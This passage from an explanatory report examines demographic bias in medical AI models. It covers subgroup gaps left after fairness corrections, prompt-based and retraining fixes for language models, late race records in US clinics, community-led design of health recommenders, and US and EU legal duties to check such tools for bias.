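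Averages for a single attribute also hid differences after the joint correction. The model detected 80.5% of deaths among Black patients, but 17 of 18 among Black women on Medicare and two of five among Black women in the "other" insurance category. Five deaths are too few to prove much, but detection also varied in larger groups. Among white patients on Medicare or "other" insurance, it ranged from 68% to 78% depending on sex and insurance, with at least 41 deaths in each group.

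Corrections do not always shift the problem elsewhere. In the opioid study, all three methods also narrowed the average differences between groups defined by combinations of attributes, such as race and age. But a developer has to check this, and the groups soon become too small to check reliably. In Al Noman and colleagues' study, three attributes produced 30 combinations. Half of these had 45 or fewer patients in the test, and the median number of deaths was five, so detecting one more death would change the share of deaths detected in a typical group by 20 percentage points.

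### Correcting language models

Few developers of health software can retrain the large language models they use, so most attempts to correct the models rely on instructions. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, reviewed 24 studies published by July 2024, 22 of which found some bias. Seven studies tried to reduce it, four by changing the instructions and three with algorithms that alter the model. Six of the seven reported an improvement.

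That success rate is weak evidence about medical advice. The three algorithms were tested on BERT, a language model from 2018, or related models, with tasks that involved emotion prediction, legal text and filling in missing words. Among the studies of instructions, one made invented patient cases more diverse and another reduced bias by adding context to the questions. The study closest to advising patients found a possible age bias in recommendations for urgent care. The review also warns that journals are less likely to publish studies that find no effect.

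Fairness instructions have done less well in newer tests on patient cases. In the triage audits described earlier, they helped one model but made others less consistent or widened the gap between groups. Larger models and longer reasoning reduced some, but not all, of the gaps in meal advice. Developers should therefore test fairness instructions on each model.

Changing what the model sees is more dependable. In *Disparity Laundering*, deleting the patient's stated race closed the gap, and so did averaging the answers over the possible identities. For two identities, a and b, the average is:

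g(x) = [ f(x, a) + f(x, b) ] / 2

f is the model's rating and x is everything else about the patient. The software has to run twice, and any indirect clues in x still affect the answer. Both methods also discard information that is sometimes useful. In the earlier swollen toe case, averaging over sex would give a man and a woman the same estimated chance of gout, too low for him and too high for her.

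Developers who can retrain a model have another option. *FairLLaVA* (Bhosale, 2026) describes extra training that reduces demographic bias in a model that works with medical images and text. The gap between groups shrank most for whichever attribute the training targeted, which is good evidence that the training works as intended but also means that developers have to name every attribute that matters. To check individual cases, Bhosale compared each patient with the most similar patient from another group. This is closer to real data than changing one word in a description, although two similar patients are never quite identical.

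### When race is missing from the record

Most of these methods require data on which group each patient belongs to, and the records often do not show it in time. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied* (Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues, 2025) studied 5.3 million adults at more than 1,000 US primary care practices. All of them eventually had a race or ethnicity on record, but it was recorded late for 73%, and at least 60 days late for more than half of the 5.3 million. The researchers excluded roughly 900,000 others for whom they found no usable entry.

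They then worked out what a health system would have seen if it had checked its care for the first three months of 2018 as soon as those months ended. Only 59% of the patients had a recorded race at that point. The check would have understated the share of Hispanic patients who had a standard blood test for diabetes by 5.6 percentage points.

The error arose because the patients with late entries were older, saw doctors more often and had more illness than the rest. If Ana joined a practice in January and staff entered her ethnicity in June, a check in April would leave out her diabetes and all the tests she had for it.

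Nationally, this distorted the gaps between groups less than it distorted each group's own figures. The early figures understated the share of patients who had the diabetes test by 5.3 percentage points for both Black and white patients, so the difference between them hardly changed. The errors were less predictable in smaller areas. In Arkansas, the early figures showed almost no difference in high blood pressure between Hispanic patients and Asian or Pacific Islander patients, but the complete records showed a difference of more than five points. At single practices, which are about the scale at which a hospital or clinic would check its own software, 13% of the estimates for a racial group were wrong by more than ten points.

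Estimating patients' missing race data does not solve the problem. A common method guesses race from first name, surname and address. Gosciak and colleagues found that it separated Hispanic patients from others very well (a score of 94%, where 50% is guessing) but did poorly for American Indian and Alaska Native patients (68%). It often overestimated how common illnesses were in minority groups, and it did not reliably make the measured gaps between groups more accurate.

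Reweighting and constraints need each patient's group only during training, so a developer can wait for late entries to be filled in. Separate cut-offs need it when the system gives advice, and a new patient's group may not be recorded by then. Small groups are a problem even when the entries exist. Wang and colleagues limited their racial comparison to Black and white patients because the other groups were too small, so their results don't show whether the corrections would help patients in those groups.

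### Designing with the people who will use it

Changing a model cannot make an unaffordable recommendation affordable. Figueroa and colleagues argue that recommenders should consider cost, food shortages, internet access and people's ability to understand health information. Most current systems personalise their advice using little more than age, sex and health habits. Advice about habits is less useful to a person with two jobs and no car, so software that covers only habits may widen health gaps even if it treats every user alike.

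They mainly propose involving the intended users from the start. They cite a review of 51 health recommenders, in which only 10 had recruited users during development and most did not say whom the system was for. They want community members to help choose the features, run the tests and spread the results. Some communities might ask for things that developers would not think of, such as mental health support that includes religious practice.

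Other suggestions go beyond the software itself. A diet recommender could use grocery receipts to learn what people in an area buy, and its developers could then work with local shops to stock more fresh food. The recommender could also direct people on low incomes to affordable shops. Users could choose which part of their health to work on and which data to share, as they did in one health coaching system.

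This argument is supported by examples, but no trial shows that such systems reduce health gaps. It is plausible because it addresses causes that reweighting cannot. But allowing for cost can lower the quality of the advice, as happened when researchers asked DeepSeek for low-cost exercise plans. Developers need to check that a cheaper plan still works, and users may be the first to notice if it doesn't.

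Collecting more data from people on low incomes also places a burden on them. Figueroa and colleagues hope that recommenders could fill the gaps in health research, but people who have had bad experiences of care may not want an app to record their shopping. Letting people withhold data would protect them but leave some of the gaps in place.

### What the law requires

US law already bans some of this bias. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 federal rule applied the ban to "patient care decision support tools", which include both AI and simple formulas. From May 2025, the rule required hospitals, clinics and insurers to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use those characteristics as inputs and to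 reduce the resulting risk of discrimination.

The rule sets no standard test and no maximum gap. The duty to look for tools depends on their inputs, so it may not cover software that omits race but infers it from other details. The general ban still covers such software, but someone would have to discover the problem first. The duty falls on the organisations that use the tools, and few clinics have the staff or data for the analyses described here.

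Better records would make the duty easier to meet. As of 2025, according to Gosciak and colleagues, the United States had no general requirement to record race promptly or uniformly. From 2027, federal rules are due to make states report certain quality-of-care measures separately by race. Some states had already gone further. California requires hospitals to publish yearly reports on health gaps with an action plan, and Michigan ties some payments in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, to narrowing gaps on five measures, including diabetes testing. These rules cover care in general, not software, but they give hospitals a reason to collect the data needed to check software.

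The European Union puts the main duty on software makers. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes AI for emergency triage as high-risk, along with AI in medical devices that need outside approval. Makers of these systems must check their training data for biases that could harm people's health or lead to discrimination, and take steps to prevent and reduce them. Under strict conditions, they may use sensitive data such as ethnicity to do this, although EU privacy law otherwise restricts its use. Without this exception, many companies could not measure the bias they must look for.

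Under the original Act, these duties were to start in August 2026 for triage software and August 2027 for medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest. A hospital that buys a triage tool in late 2026 may therefore be unable to rely on these duties.

General chatbots fit neither system well, because the companies behind them are not usually federally funded health programmes and do not usually sell them as medical devices. These companies are therefore probably the least likely to have a legal duty to check their software's health advice for bias, even though that advice reaches more people than any other software's.
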